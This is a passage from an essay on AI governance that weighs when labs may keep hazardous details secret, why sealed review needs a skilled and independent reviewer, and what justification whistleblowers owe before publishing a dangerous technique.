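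A lab with a genuine concern may be unable to name the hazard publicly, because if the danger lies in a single idea, naming it would give it away. The lab can instead name the general category in public and explain the rest to a reviewer under seal. But a lab with something to hide can appear to submit to review by sending a sealed file to an office where no one is able to understand it. The reviewer's skill and independence therefore matter as much as confidentiality.

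Employees can't use the third question to justify revealing everything about a subject their employer has publicised. OpenAI's announcement about Astra's mathematics made it unreasonable to treat the model's mathematical ability as a secret, but gave nobody a reason to publish how the company trained Astra.

Disclosers should answer similar questions. Someone who publishes a dangerous technique in the public interest should be able to explain what it proves, why a less revealing fact wouldn't prove it, and why a sealed copy wouldn't have been enough. If she can't, her appeal to the public's right to know may be as much of a pretext as a lab's appeal to safety.
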